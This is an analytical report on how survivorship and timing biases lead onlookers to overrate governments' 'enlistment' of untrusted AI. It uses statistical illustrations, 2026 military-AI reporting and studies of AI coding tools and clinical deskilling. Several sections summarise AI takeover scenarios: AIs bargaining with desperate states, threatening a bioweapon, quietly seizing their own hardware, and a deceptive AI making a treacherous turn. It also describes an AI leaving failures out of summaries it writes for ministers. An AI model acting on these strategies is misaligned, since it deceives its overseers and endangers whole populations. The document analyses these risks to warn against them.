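# Survivorship and timing bias in judging whether enlisting an AI succeeded

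## What it means to enlist an untrusted AI, and how others judge the result

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from the cases that remain visible, when failures are more likely than successes to drop out of view. Timing bias is the error of judging a decision before its harms have had time to appear. As AI systems grow more capable, governments and armed movements facing defeat may have to decide whether to give an AI real power without knowing where its loyalty lies. Other leaders in trouble will look at how the early attempts turned out before they decide whether to do the same. If successes are easier to see than failures, and the harms appear only after the victory, these biases will lead those leaders to think the practice works better than it does.

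In a hypothetical case, a government is losing a civil war. Its army is short of fuel, the rebels read its radio traffic, and the capital will probably fall by autumn. The government hands its cyber operations and military logistics to an AI that none of its engineers can vet. Within three weeks, fuel arrives where the army needs it, the rebels' communications fail, and the army wins a battle that almost everyone expected it to lose. Three other governments, each facing its own crisis, are watching.

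The government's move is an *enlistment*, in which a faction gives an AI real operational power (over weapons, networks, money or administration) to beat a rival. The term covers letting a system decide which brigade gets the ammunition, but not asking a chatbot to polish a speech. An *untrusted AI* is one whose goals and loyalty its users cannot verify, even if it is perfectly loyal. The three watching governments are *onlookers*, actors in crisis who look at earlier enlistments and decide whether to copy them.

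A government that expects to fall within months is not going to work out how to verify an AI's goals, which is hard even for people with time and good laboratories. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them for what they do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that this leaves the reasons for the behaviour largely unknown, since many different goals could produce it. The most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes act differently when they can. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), researchers have built demonstration "sleeper agents", which hide their real goals until they can act on them.

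### Why a losing side takes the gamble

A secure government would probably refuse to enlist an untrusted AI, but a desperate one might not. In an example from *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), a decision-maker can take a certain payoff of 1 or flip a fair coin to win or lose 10. The flip is worth zero on average, so anyone who must live with the loss takes the 1. But someone so close to ruin that they will never have to pay the 10 can ignore the possible loss, which makes the flip worth 5 to them. Political scientists call the wartime version "gambling for resurrection". Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, modelled citizens who know much less about a foreign war than their leader does, and so judge the leader by how the war turns out. Under that rule a leader may continue a failing war that well-informed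 citizens would end, because stopping now means losing office. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, found that leaders can become more willing to take risks simply because they have to keep part of their supporters loyal. These political models are about human leaders, but they carry over easily to enlisting an AI. The leader who signs the enlistment order will be ruined anyway if the war is lost, while the population will have to live with whatever the AI turns out to be.

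### Who expects an AI to bargain with the desperate

In the invented case the government approaches the AI, but several writers expect the AI to approach governments. Lukas Gloor's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) lists this among the backup plans open to a superintelligent AI, one vastly more capable than human experts. The AI could send copies of its code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments that have little to lose and a lot to gain. It would promise to help them dominate the world if they built a second version and gave it access to all their strategic resources.

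Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, gave a fuller account in 2023 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Patel asked him how misaligned AIs (AIs with goals their makers did not intend) could take power from humans. One route Shulman described is trade. An AI that has escaped its developers' control finds a country that lags in AI or is on bad terms with the rest of the world, such as North Korea, Russia or China, and offers it the technology to catch up. In return, the country supplies labour and physical infrastructure for robots and server farms, which the AI will control. Shulman granted that the country would have trouble trusting the AI. He thought the AI could ease this problem by handing over some things with "verifiable immediate benefits" and by pointing out that someone else might take the deal.

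An immediate benefit that a government can check is good evidence that the AI is capable, but very poor evidence about what the AI will do once it has the server farms. Unfortunately, this benefit is the part of the bargain that outsiders are most likely to see.

Patel asked what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman answered that the AI would have plenty of arguments: it has no particular hostility to humans, it could easily treat its partners well afterwards, and if they refused, it would just make the offer to a rival. It could also make threats, including releasing a bioweapon and giving the cure to those who surrender. In another scenario Shulman described, the AIs quietly take over the computers they run on, and people keep building robots for them without anyone having made a deal.

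*Cortes AI Risk and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests one reason such a powerful system might need human partners. If several groups of AIs are competing, one of them might need human help to win before the others move. The essay also allows for a better outcome than most of this literature does. An AI might keep its promises to its allies because it wants a reputation for honest dealing.

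The blogger Scott Alexander considers the human side in "Tales of Takeover in CCF-World", on Astral Codex Ten. The post explores a forecast in which AI progress is fast but continuous, so no single system leaps ahead of the rest. Alexander compares the result to colonial history. A local leader who was losing a civil war would offer the British a foothold in exchange for military aid, and the other side then had to make a deal with the French to keep up. After enough of these deals, Europeans owned the whole country. Alexander imagines the United States putting a few AIs in key positions to gain an advantage over China, and China doing the same, with both leaving the question of the AIs' loyalty for later. In exchange for their help, AIs might want rights once they have formed factions of their own.

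In Alexander's story, everyone understood what was happening but still couldn't coordinate well enough to stop it, which counts against the view that bad information is the main problem. If that is the usual pattern, a more accurate record of past enlistments would change little, since a government whose enemy has an AI will want one too, whatever the record shows. But the wish to match an enemy explains only what the direct enemy does. The three onlookers in the invented case are not at war with the government that enlisted the AI, and their own rivals may have no such AI yet. They act on their impression of how well the gamble worked, which can be wrong.

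Rendall and colleagues make a narrower suggestion that does not depend on superintelligence. They write that automating decisions about launching nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

These sources do not all support the idea independently. Rendall and colleagues quote Gloor on the bargain itself. Alexander credits Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, with help on his scenarios. Shulman mentioned an OpenAI employee's comparisons between AI and the conquistadors, apparently those in Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020). Their agreement shows little more than that a small circle of people has found the scenario plausible, for reasons that a reader can inspect.

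### Did it work?

Suppose a minister in one of the watching governments asks whether the enlistment worked. That question has three parts, which can have different answers: whether the faction gained, whether the AI caused the gain, and whether the faction still controls its own affairs.

Battles are public, so outsiders can easily see whether a faction recovered after enlisting an AI, but it is much harder to tell whether the AI caused the recovery. Factions enlist an AI when things look worst, and some factions at their lowest point recover without one, because the enemy runs out of money or an ally turns up. Suppose ten governments on the edge of defeat each enlist an AI, and four recover, but three of those would have recovered anyway. An onlooker who credits the AI with every recovery would count four successes, although it made the difference in only one of the ten cases.

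Whether the faction still controls the AI is even harder to judge, because the faction itself may not know. Shulman told Patel that humans could lose control of AI systems without noticing, and that everything would then seem to be going well, with cheerful reports coming in. A minister who asks the winning government whether it is still in charge will get a sincere yes that may be worthless as evidence. It would be better to ask whether the government could switch the AI off tomorrow and still move fuel and pay its soldiers.

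Onlookers usually judge the decision to enlist an AI by its result, because they cannot see whether it was sensible when it was made. Citizens in Downs and Rocke's model judge their leader's decisions in much the same way. Onlookers are worse off in one respect, because the result they see may not be the final one.

An *early win* is an enlistment that looks successful when onlookers judge it, whatever happens later. A *lasting success* is an enlistment that achieved its aim and left the faction in control of its own affairs. A *late cost* is harm from the enlistment that appears only after onlookers have judged it. Forethought describes an early win that is not a lasting success, in which plotters who unknowingly rely on a deceptively misaligned AI might well carry out their coup, but then hold power only until the AI seizes it. This is an example of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls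 a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough.

Harm can also appear late when the AI is entirely loyal. In the invented war, the government could find two years later that its supply officers have left, nobody has kept up the old procedures, and the state can no longer function without a system it does not understand. On the day of victory, an observer could not distinguish this enlistment from a lasting success or from one that ends in a coup by the AI.

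### How the record misleads

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. The American military was inclined to armour its bombers where returning planes had the most hits, but planes hit in their most vulnerable parts were the least likely to return. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to estimate how dangerous a hit was from the surviving planes alone, in wartime memoranda reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). The popular scene in which he corrects the officers is mostly a later reconstruction, as Casselman explains in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*.

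Wald knew how many planes had set out. In his worked example, 400 left and 380 came back. Onlookers judging whether enlisting an AI succeeds would not have the equivalent total, because nobody keeps a list of the factions that have secretly handed their networks to an AI. An onlooker who can name four successes can't tell whether they came from five attempts or fifty.

Timing bias can mislead even an onlooker who has a complete list of enlistments. If they read it six weeks after the battles, it will omit any harms that take longer to appear. Rendall and colleagues see a similar error in attitudes to nuclear weapons. They regard the eventual failure of deterrence as a statistical near-certainty, yet states behave as if it will always succeed because it has succeeded so far. They fear that apparent success in making AI safe would breed the same complacency. Even if they overestimate the risk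 of nuclear war, a clean record over a short period is weak evidence about a danger that takes longer to arrive.

*Selection neglect* is a reader's mistake of treating the cases they happen to see as if they were all the cases. A minister who knows that failed enlistments tend to disappear from the record can avoid it by discounting the successes, as a sensible investor does with the funds in a brochure. An onlooker's judgement can therefore improve if someone recovers the missing cases or if the onlooker learns to allow for them.

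### What kinds of evidence exist

No case of a faction knowingly enlisting a disloyal AI is on record, but that is only weak reassurance. Forethought notes that people are less likely to attempt a coup with an AI that is obviously misaligned, so the cases to worry about are mostly ones where the faction does not know the AI is disloyal. A disloyal AI that was still serving well would be recorded as loyal. Limited capabilities also help explain the lack of cases. Forethought judged in April 2025 that AI would need capabilities far beyond those of the time before it notably raised the risk of coups, although running a supply network requires much less.

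The evidence is therefore indirect. The bargaining proposals are arguments about what an AI might do, and gambling for resurrection comes from formal models of human leaders. Mathematical models of learning can show how far a biased record would distort beliefs, but only by assuming how many failures are missing from it. Experiments can test whether people copy the successes they see, though with far less at stake than in a war. Some factions in history bargained with dangerous allies when their survival was at stake, but those allies were human, and the cases historians know best are the ones that left good records, which is itself a form of survivorship bias. We can observe how current AI systems behave when they are tested and when they are trusted with real work, but those conditions are very different from those of a collapsing state.

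## Why failed enlistments go unseen

When a faction that enlisted an AI loses its war, everyone learns that it lost but may never learn that it had enlisted an AI. Onlookers then treat the case as an ordinary defeat and don't count it as an enlistment. A winning faction still has its archives and press office, so it can reveal that it enlisted an AI if it wants to.

There are no known cases to count, so the reasons for expecting failed enlistments to go unseen come from research on how companies learn from one another and from what the US military has and hasn't disclosed about its own AI in 2026.

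### Losers disappear

Companies copy other companies, but they can only observe the ones that still exist, and the business press mostly writes about the most successful of those. Denrell showed in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that a risky practice with no effect on performance across all companies can seem to improve performance among the survivors.

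In an invented example, a hundred firms adopt a safe practice and earn 5 each. Another hundred adopt a risky one; fifty of them earn 10, and the other fifty earn nothing and close. Both practices earn 5 on average. But someone who surveys the industry a year later finds a hundred safe firms earning 5 and fifty risky firms earning 10, and concludes from their truthful answers that the risky practice pays twice as well. The risky practice could look better even if it were worse on average. If the lucky firms earned only 8, it would average 4, but the survey would still show 8 against 5.

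The example fits war imperfectly, because a faction close to defeat has no safe option. Most factions that refuse an AI and fight on will also lose and disappear. If this were the only effect, people who looked only at survivors would overrate both fighting on and enlisting an AI, and might not favour either.

Failed enlistments go unseen mainly because enlistment can be secret. If a government secretly enlists an AI and still falls, onlookers record a failure of fighting on, just as they would if it had relied on human staff. The case is therefore missing from the failures of enlistment, and it makes refusing an AI look worse than it is.

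Some failed factions merge into the winning side instead of being destroyed. Their officers take new posts, and the victor gets their archives. The victor may also get the AI and prefer to use it secretly.

### Secrecy, embarrassment and advertising

Governments at war conceal many kinds of failure. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. Nothing suggests that AI was at fault. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press story in The Straits Times, reports that the Pentagon released few details for nine months. The soldiers' families then received the Army's report of nearly 400 pages, with more than 50 blanked out. It concluded that the Army had made every effort to protect the soldiers, though some of their comrades had told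 reporters that commanders ignored warnings about the site. The United States has a free press and was in no danger of being conquered. A government fighting for its survival would have stronger reasons to hide a failure of its AI, since admitting it would tell the enemy where to attack.

Governments choose which secrets to release, and they release the flattering ones. Secrecy hides some successes too, since a faction with a working AI may not want its enemies to know. Denrell told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly. A leader who gave the army's logistics to an unvetted AI and then lost would want to leave the AI out of the story, as would the officials who approved it.

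Suppliers have the opposite motive, because they want to sell to the next customer. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* recounts that less than two weeks into the war, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described how the military was using the Maven Smart System, which gathers intelligence and proposes strikes. He was speaking at a conference run by Palantir, the company that makes the system. There was nothing improper about that, but companies don't normally use their conferences to publicize their failures. An AI that offered its own services to governments, as Gloor and Shulman imagine, would be both the product and the seller, so it could show each new government only its best results.

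### When the AI writes the record

The people in these examples know what they are concealing, but if an AI runs a faction's communications, the faction's own leaders may not find out that something has failed.

Such an AI might summarise messages from the front, keep the logs and answer the minister's questions. It could mislead the minister without forging anything, by leaving a lost convoy out of the morning summary or blaming a shortage on enemy action. The minister would then give onlookers a false account in good faith.

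Officials already use AI to draft some of the documents that their overseers read. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon's technology chief said that using AI to write an annual report required by Congress cut staff time from 200 hours to five. The appeal is clear, since the number of reports the Defense Department owes Congress rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. There is no evidence that any of these drafts has misled anyone, but a person who has spent five hours on a report is less likely to notice what is missing from it than one who has spent 200.

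An AI that controls the record still can't alter another country's satellite images or stop a soldier from telling his family what happened. It could most easily hide failures that show up mainly in records, such as stolen money or supplies that never reached a remote depot.

### Two hundred enlistments

The effect on onlookers' beliefs depends on how many failures go unseen compared with successes. Suppose 200 factions enlist an AI. After six months, 130 of the enlistments look like wins and 70 have failed, so the success rate so far is 65 per cent. Onlookers hear of 90 per cent of the wins and 30 per cent of the failures. They know of 117 wins and 21 failures, so the success rate they see is 85 per cent.

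The table shows the same 200 cases with other reporting rates, all of them invented.

| Share of wins that onlookers hear about | Share of failures that they hear about | Wins known | Failures known | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 117 | 21 | 85% |
| 90% | 60% | 117 | 42 | 74% |
| 30% | 30% | 39 | 21 | 65% |
| 50% | 90% | 65 | 63 | 51% |

In the third row, onlookers miss most of the cases but still get the right estimate, because secrecy hides wins and failures equally. The error depends on the ratio between the two reporting rates, which is 3 in the first row and appears as upside salience in the model later in the report.

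A larger sample doesn't help either. With 2,000 enlistments and the rates in the first row, onlookers would know of 1,170 wins and 210 failures. They would still put the success rate at 85 per cent, and they would be much surer of it.

### Military AI in 2026

The American campaign against Iran is a real case in which successes were easier to see than failures. It isn't an example of a desperate faction enlisting an untrusted AI, because the United States was not losing and the systems are not known to be disloyal. The problems investigators have described are bad data and people relying too much on software.

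The Pentagon and the press gave many figures on what the military had done with AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, recount that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign that reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. The Pentagon had set July as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its most important AI projects. It missed the deadline, and when Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August, it had not said how the projects were going.

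A strike count measures how fast a military is striking, but not whether it hit the right targets or whether hitting them helped. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, concluded that AI had greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes but had not led to strategic success. Much earlier, when reports had just linked Claude to operations in Venezuela and Iran, the policy analyst Giorgos Verdi told Euronews that both operations seemed very effective. He worried that this perceived success would tempt the United States to drop more of its safeguards, including human oversight.

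The public took much longer to learn about AI's part in the worst known targeting error of the war. On 28 February two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. By 11 March The New York Times (2026) had reported preliminary findings that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the school as a military target.

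It was harder to tell whether AI had contributed. A week later, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, not AI, as Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Bloomberg did not report until September that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. An analyst had noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

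Both accounts could be right, since people made the mistake of trusting the software to catch other people's mistakes. But anyone judging whether AI-assisted targeting worked would have learned of the 1,000 targets within days, and would have waited half a year for a disputed account of what went wrong at Minab. The Pentagon's own report was nearly complete for months, and in October officials intended to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

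Nobody could have hidden the destruction of a school for long, but smaller failures are likely to stay unknown unless someone has the job of looking for them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's AI oversight on 14 October. As of February, the Pentagon had filled three of the ten posts in its responsible-AI division, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). As of April, it still had to finish 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan. The council meant to share problems and solutions across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

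The auditors also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in real operations, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain these answers. But if nobody monitors a system after deployment, people will record its failures only when they are too large to miss.

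The Pentagon has also shrunk the independent office that tests new weapons of all kinds. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, as Defense News reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or finished testing. The GAO warned that weapons might now reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not confirm any cases. This is weak reassurance, because a smaller testing office would find fewer such cases even if there were more of them.

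No one has a full list of the projects. The Pentagon's research and engineering office estimates that it knows about only 70 to 80 per cent of what the armed services are developing in AI and several other fields, The Washington Times (2026) reported. The GAO examined AI purchases by four agencies, including the Defense Department, and found that none was systematically collecting the lessons. Officials said their policies did not require it, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. Much of this is ordinary bureaucratic neglect, which can keep failures out of the record even when nobody is trying to hide them.

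### Failures that leave no observers

The most extreme failure, in which an enlisted AI destroyed humanity, would leave nobody to report it. Any record that someone is alive to read will therefore contain no such cases, whether the risk is high or low.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, studied this problem for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. In their simplest model, P is the probability that a disaster occurs in some period of the past, and Q is the probability that humanity survives it. For people who exist now, the probability that it occurred is

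PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Take P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, and imagine a thousand planets like Earth. The disaster strikes 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves people alive on 550 planets, of which only 50, or one in eleven, have had the disaster. The real chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. As Q falls towards zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that we should have no confidence in estimates based on the historical record for events that would certainly have killed everyone.

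In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but argues that it leaves out half of the evidence. Humanity's long survival is itself a reason to think that deadly disasters are rare. Thomas argues that this cancels the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe, so that over a long history the observed rate of disasters is a fair guide to the true one.

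An invented case illustrates the size of the two effects. Suppose humanity has lived through eleven periods, any eruption has a one-in-ten chance of sparing it, and the rocks show exactly one eruption. The chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times more likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is about four times more likely if the chance is 1 in 2, because at 1 in 11 most survivors would find no eruptions. Together, the evidence favours the lower risk by about 70 to 1. Someone who considered only the second comparison would wrongly favour the higher risk.

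*Against Anthropic Shadow* questions whether death makes any difference to the reasoning. It describes an imaginary disaster that never kills anyone but sometimes turns the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky have ordinary evidence that such disasters are rare or mild. It is hard to see why that evidence should become worthless if the disaster kills people instead.

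Thomas seems to have the stronger argument, but it does little to reassure anyone about enlistment, because it doesn't remove ordinary survivorship bias. In one of Thomas's examples, a man finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and learns that none has had a fatal heart attack. This tells him almost nothing about the diet, because he chose only people who had already lived to a hundred. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached a hundred, that would be good evidence. A minister who collects stories of governments that an AI saved is likewise choosing only cases that turned out well.

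Thomas's result also depends on a long history, and the history of enlistment would be short. If every enlistment carried a 5 per cent risk of killing everyone (another invented number), humanity would still have a 60 per cent chance of surviving the first ten. Ten safe enlistments would therefore be only weak evidence that the risk was low.

### When failures are easier to see

Onlookers may hear too much about failures rather than too little, because a faction's enemies want the world to know about its mistakes. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* describes Iranian embassies still posting about the dead children months after the Minab strike. Critics were also quick to blame AI, according to Albergotti, whose sources thought humans were responsible. If those sources were entirely right, some onlookers counted a human failure as an AI failure.

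Successes can also go unreported. A victorious leader may prefer to credit the army, or may want to keep using the AI without an enemy knowing. In the last row of the table, onlookers hear about 90 per cent of failures but only half of successes. They would put the success rate at 51 per cent when it is really 65, and some would decide against enlisting an AI as a result.

The Minab disaster did not stop adoption, so it doesn't support the idea that a single disaster could matter more than any success rate by frightening everyone away. On 1 May, two months after the strike, the Pentagon increased the number of companies authorised to supply advanced AI for its most secret networks from one to eight. In June a presidential memorandum called for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Kane and Chaudhry connect the Pentagon's decision to its dispute with Anthropic over limits on the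 use of Claude, so that decision wasn't a judgement of how the targeting had gone.

This is only one case, and the people who died at Minab had not chosen to use the AI. A government that lost its own capital because its AI turned on it would frighten other governments much more. Even then, the example would best deter governments that could safely refuse to use an AI, and would do least to stop a leader already gambling for resurrection.

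Onlookers are most likely to hear about a failure if it kills people in public and leaves an enemy who knows that an AI was involved. Even then, they have to believe the enemy's account, which a government allied with the failed faction may dismiss as propaganda. A secret enlistment that goes wrong inside a ministry is much easier to miss. The enemy may not know there was an AI, and if the faction then collapses, the few officials who did know probably won't want to talk about it.

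## Why the costs arrive after the verdict

Even a complete list of enlistments, including failures, would mislead anyone who read it too early. An enlisted AI can deliver fuel within weeks, while most of the harm it might do takes months or years to appear. Onlookers in trouble themselves can't wait that long before judging whether the enlistment succeeded.

Nobody has followed a real enlistment over time, so the evidence on delay comes from ordinary uses of AI in software, medicine and customer service, and from historical bargains with dangerous allies. The calculations use invented numbers.

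### What goes wrong, and roughly when

In the invented civil war, the AI got fuel to the army within three weeks by writing software that connected the depots to the railways and the customs office. The first problems to appear later would probably be maintenance difficulties and hidden errors in that software. A few months later, the railways might change their timetable and break the connection, and the engineers might find that they can't understand the code. Or the AI might have been miscounting stock at one depot, which did no harm in a short campaign but leaves a garrison without heating the next winter.

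The loss of human skill would take longer. Supply officers who no longer plan convoys get worse at it, some of them leave, and new recruits never learn how. As long as the AI is running, nobody has a reason to notice.

After a year or so, the government depends on the AI. In the first week, it could have switched the system off and gone back to its old, bad way of moving fuel. The old way no longer exists, and switching the system off would stop the fuel and the soldiers' pay on the same day.

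A government in that position will make concessions. The AI, or the company that supplies it, might ask for data centres that no inspector may enter, or for a say in who runs the ministry. The government may also make concessions without being threatened or even asked. An official trying to fix a broken payroll system may give the AI access to the treasury because that is the quickest repair.

The government loses control at the end of this sequence. Ministers still sign the orders, but they can no longer refuse what the AI proposes. A disloyal AI could end the government's control sooner by seizing power, or deliberately wait until it was strong enough. But the earlier costs would arise even with a loyal AI.

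The claim that the costs arrive after the verdict is a reasoned guess, and some could come first. The escaped AI in Shulman's scenario asks for labour and server farms at the start. A leader can at least weigh those demands before agreeing to them.

### Why crisis brings the verdict forward

A leader who expects to lose power in ten weeks cannot use a report that comes out in a year. If the three governments watching must decide in the autumn, they will judge by what they can see then, which is a won battle. Acting on incomplete evidence may be the best they can do, but they would be wrong to assume that harms that have not had time to emerge will never appear.

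Some leaders won't make that mistake but will enlist an AI anyway, because they are gambling for resurrection. Better evidence would do little to change their minds. It could matter more to the generals and coalition partners whose agreement they need, and to governments in a serious but survivable crisis, which have the most to lose by copying a bad bargain.

Wars also have an obvious moment for judging, when the siege lifts or the enemy signs terms and reporters file their stories and go home. No such event marks the point at which a ministry no longer knows how to run a railway. Clinical trial researchers decide in advance how long to follow their patients, but onlookers tend to stop watching a war when the fighting stops.

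Hurrying can also make the later problems worse. Engineers skip tests, commanders send supply officers to the front, and nobody writes down how the old system worked. These shortcuts speed up the early win, so the enlistments that look most impressive after six weeks may include some of the ones that turn out worst.

### From 65 per cent to 30 per cent

In the earlier illustration, 200 factions enlisted an AI. After six months, 130 of the enlistments looked like successes and 70 had failed. Suppose 70 of those 130 factions later lose control of their own affairs. That leaves 60 lasting successes out of 200, or 30 per cent.

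| Measure | Successes | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting successes, all enlistments | 60 | 200 | 30% |
| Early wins, all enlistments | 130 | 200 | 65% |
| Early wins, only enlistments that onlookers hear about | 117 | 138 | 85% |

Judging too early raises the apparent success rate from 30 to 65 per cent, and missing most of the failures raises it to 85. An observer who recovered every missing failure but still judged too early would think that enlistment worked more than twice as often as it does.

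This depends heavily on how many winners later lose control, which nobody knows. If only 13 of the 130 did, the rate of lasting success would be 58.5 per cent, and judging early would be a fairly small error.

### A fast-growing practice has a young record

The error gets worse if enlistment spreads quickly. Suppose the total number of enlistments doubles every three months and late costs take twelve months to appear. If the total is 1,600 today, it was 100 a year ago, four doublings earlier. Only those 100 enlistments, one in sixteen, are old enough for their late costs to have appeared.

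If the total number of cases doubles every T months and the costs take D months to appear, the share of cases old enough to show them is (1/2)^(D/T). The table gives that share for several growth rates.

| Total doubles every | Costs appear after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |

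If we apply the proportions from the 200 cases to the 1,600, and assume for simplicity that factions win or lose their wars at once, there are 1,040 early wins. Among the 100 oldest enlistments, 65 were early wins, and 35 of those factions have since lost control. An onlooker with a perfect list would count 1,005 intact successes out of 1,600, or 63 per cent. Only 480 of those will last, and the other 525 factions will later lose control.

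An onlooker who considered only the 100 oldest cases would get the right answer, 30 per cent. This is harder with realistic numbers. If there have been sixteen enlistments, only one is old enough to judge, and anyone who dislikes how it turned out can call it bad luck. The oldest cases also involve the oldest AI systems, so a minister can always reply that the new ones are better, and may be right.

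No practice can keep doubling every three months for long. When growth slows, the average case on record gets older and the late costs start to show, but by then most of the factions that were going to enlist an AI have done so.

### Software that is quick to write

Open-source software projects are unusually good places to observe delayed costs because they keep a dated public record of every change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compares 806 projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that never did. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI that can change many files at once and test its own work. The study dates each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor settings file.

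In the first month, adopters added three to five times as much code as they would have otherwise. Two months later, that gain had gone. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by an average of 30 per cent, and complexity, a measure of how hard the code is to follow, rose by 42 per cent. Both stayed up. A manager who reported success after four weeks would have had to report messier code and no extra speed after four months.

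Messier code probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown. He et al. estimate that code complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel the gain in speed. They suspect that many developers tried the tool, got frustrated and stopped using it. Volunteers on a hobby project can do that quickly. Much of the rise in warnings also came from there being more code.

Later work confirms the rise in complexity more clearly than the loss of speed. In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied coding agents, which write whole changes with little supervision. In 401 projects with no sign of earlier AI tools, the number of changes rose by 36 per cent on average, and the projects were still adding extra code six months later. In 117 projects that already used AI editors, the agents brought little or no lasting gain in speed. Complexity rose by about 39 per cent in both groups.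 Some projects had begun to diverge from their comparison group before adopting agents, which makes the exact figures less certain.

Careful teams may avoid some of the added complexity. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the projects where agents were the first AI tool. Complexity rose by 27 per cent in projects that kept written instructions for the AI and by 53 per cent in those that didn't. Teams that write instructions are probably more disciplined in other ways, so the instructions themselves may explain little of the difference. A government that expects to lose its capital has little discipline of either kind.

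Code that scores badly on complexity isn't necessarily harder to work with. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a randomised trial, found no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code differed from other code in how efficiently people could later extend it. By one automated score, code from habitual AI users was slightly better.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) may explain the mixed results. Pan, Zhang and colleagues built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from the histories of 50 real projects. AI agents did each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from the code they had written in the earlier tasks. The agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code.

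That disadvantage disappeared when the agents' earlier work passed all its tests, so the style of the code wasn't the main problem. But two-thirds of the time, the earlier work contained errors that the tests for previous tasks would have caught, and the agents never saw those tests. In one case, an agent split its input wrongly in the first task, then reused the faulty logic in the second. When agents started from code with such errors, only 1.9 per cent of their tasks ended with everything working.

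As with the miscounted depot, the error is there from the first day but does no harm until someone relies on it. A possible remedy is to check that everything that used to work still works before going further. A ministry at war would have few such checks and good reasons to skip the ones it had.

### Doctors with the AI switched off

Lost skill is hard to observe because it shows only when people have to work without the machine. Four Polish clinics happened to provide those conditions. In late 2021 they introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, and then used it on some days but not others.

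*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors were very experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be quite small or very large.

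In randomised trials, the same kind of AI raised detection by about 8 points while it was on. A clinic that checked only its AI-assisted results could therefore see an improvement while its doctors were getting worse.

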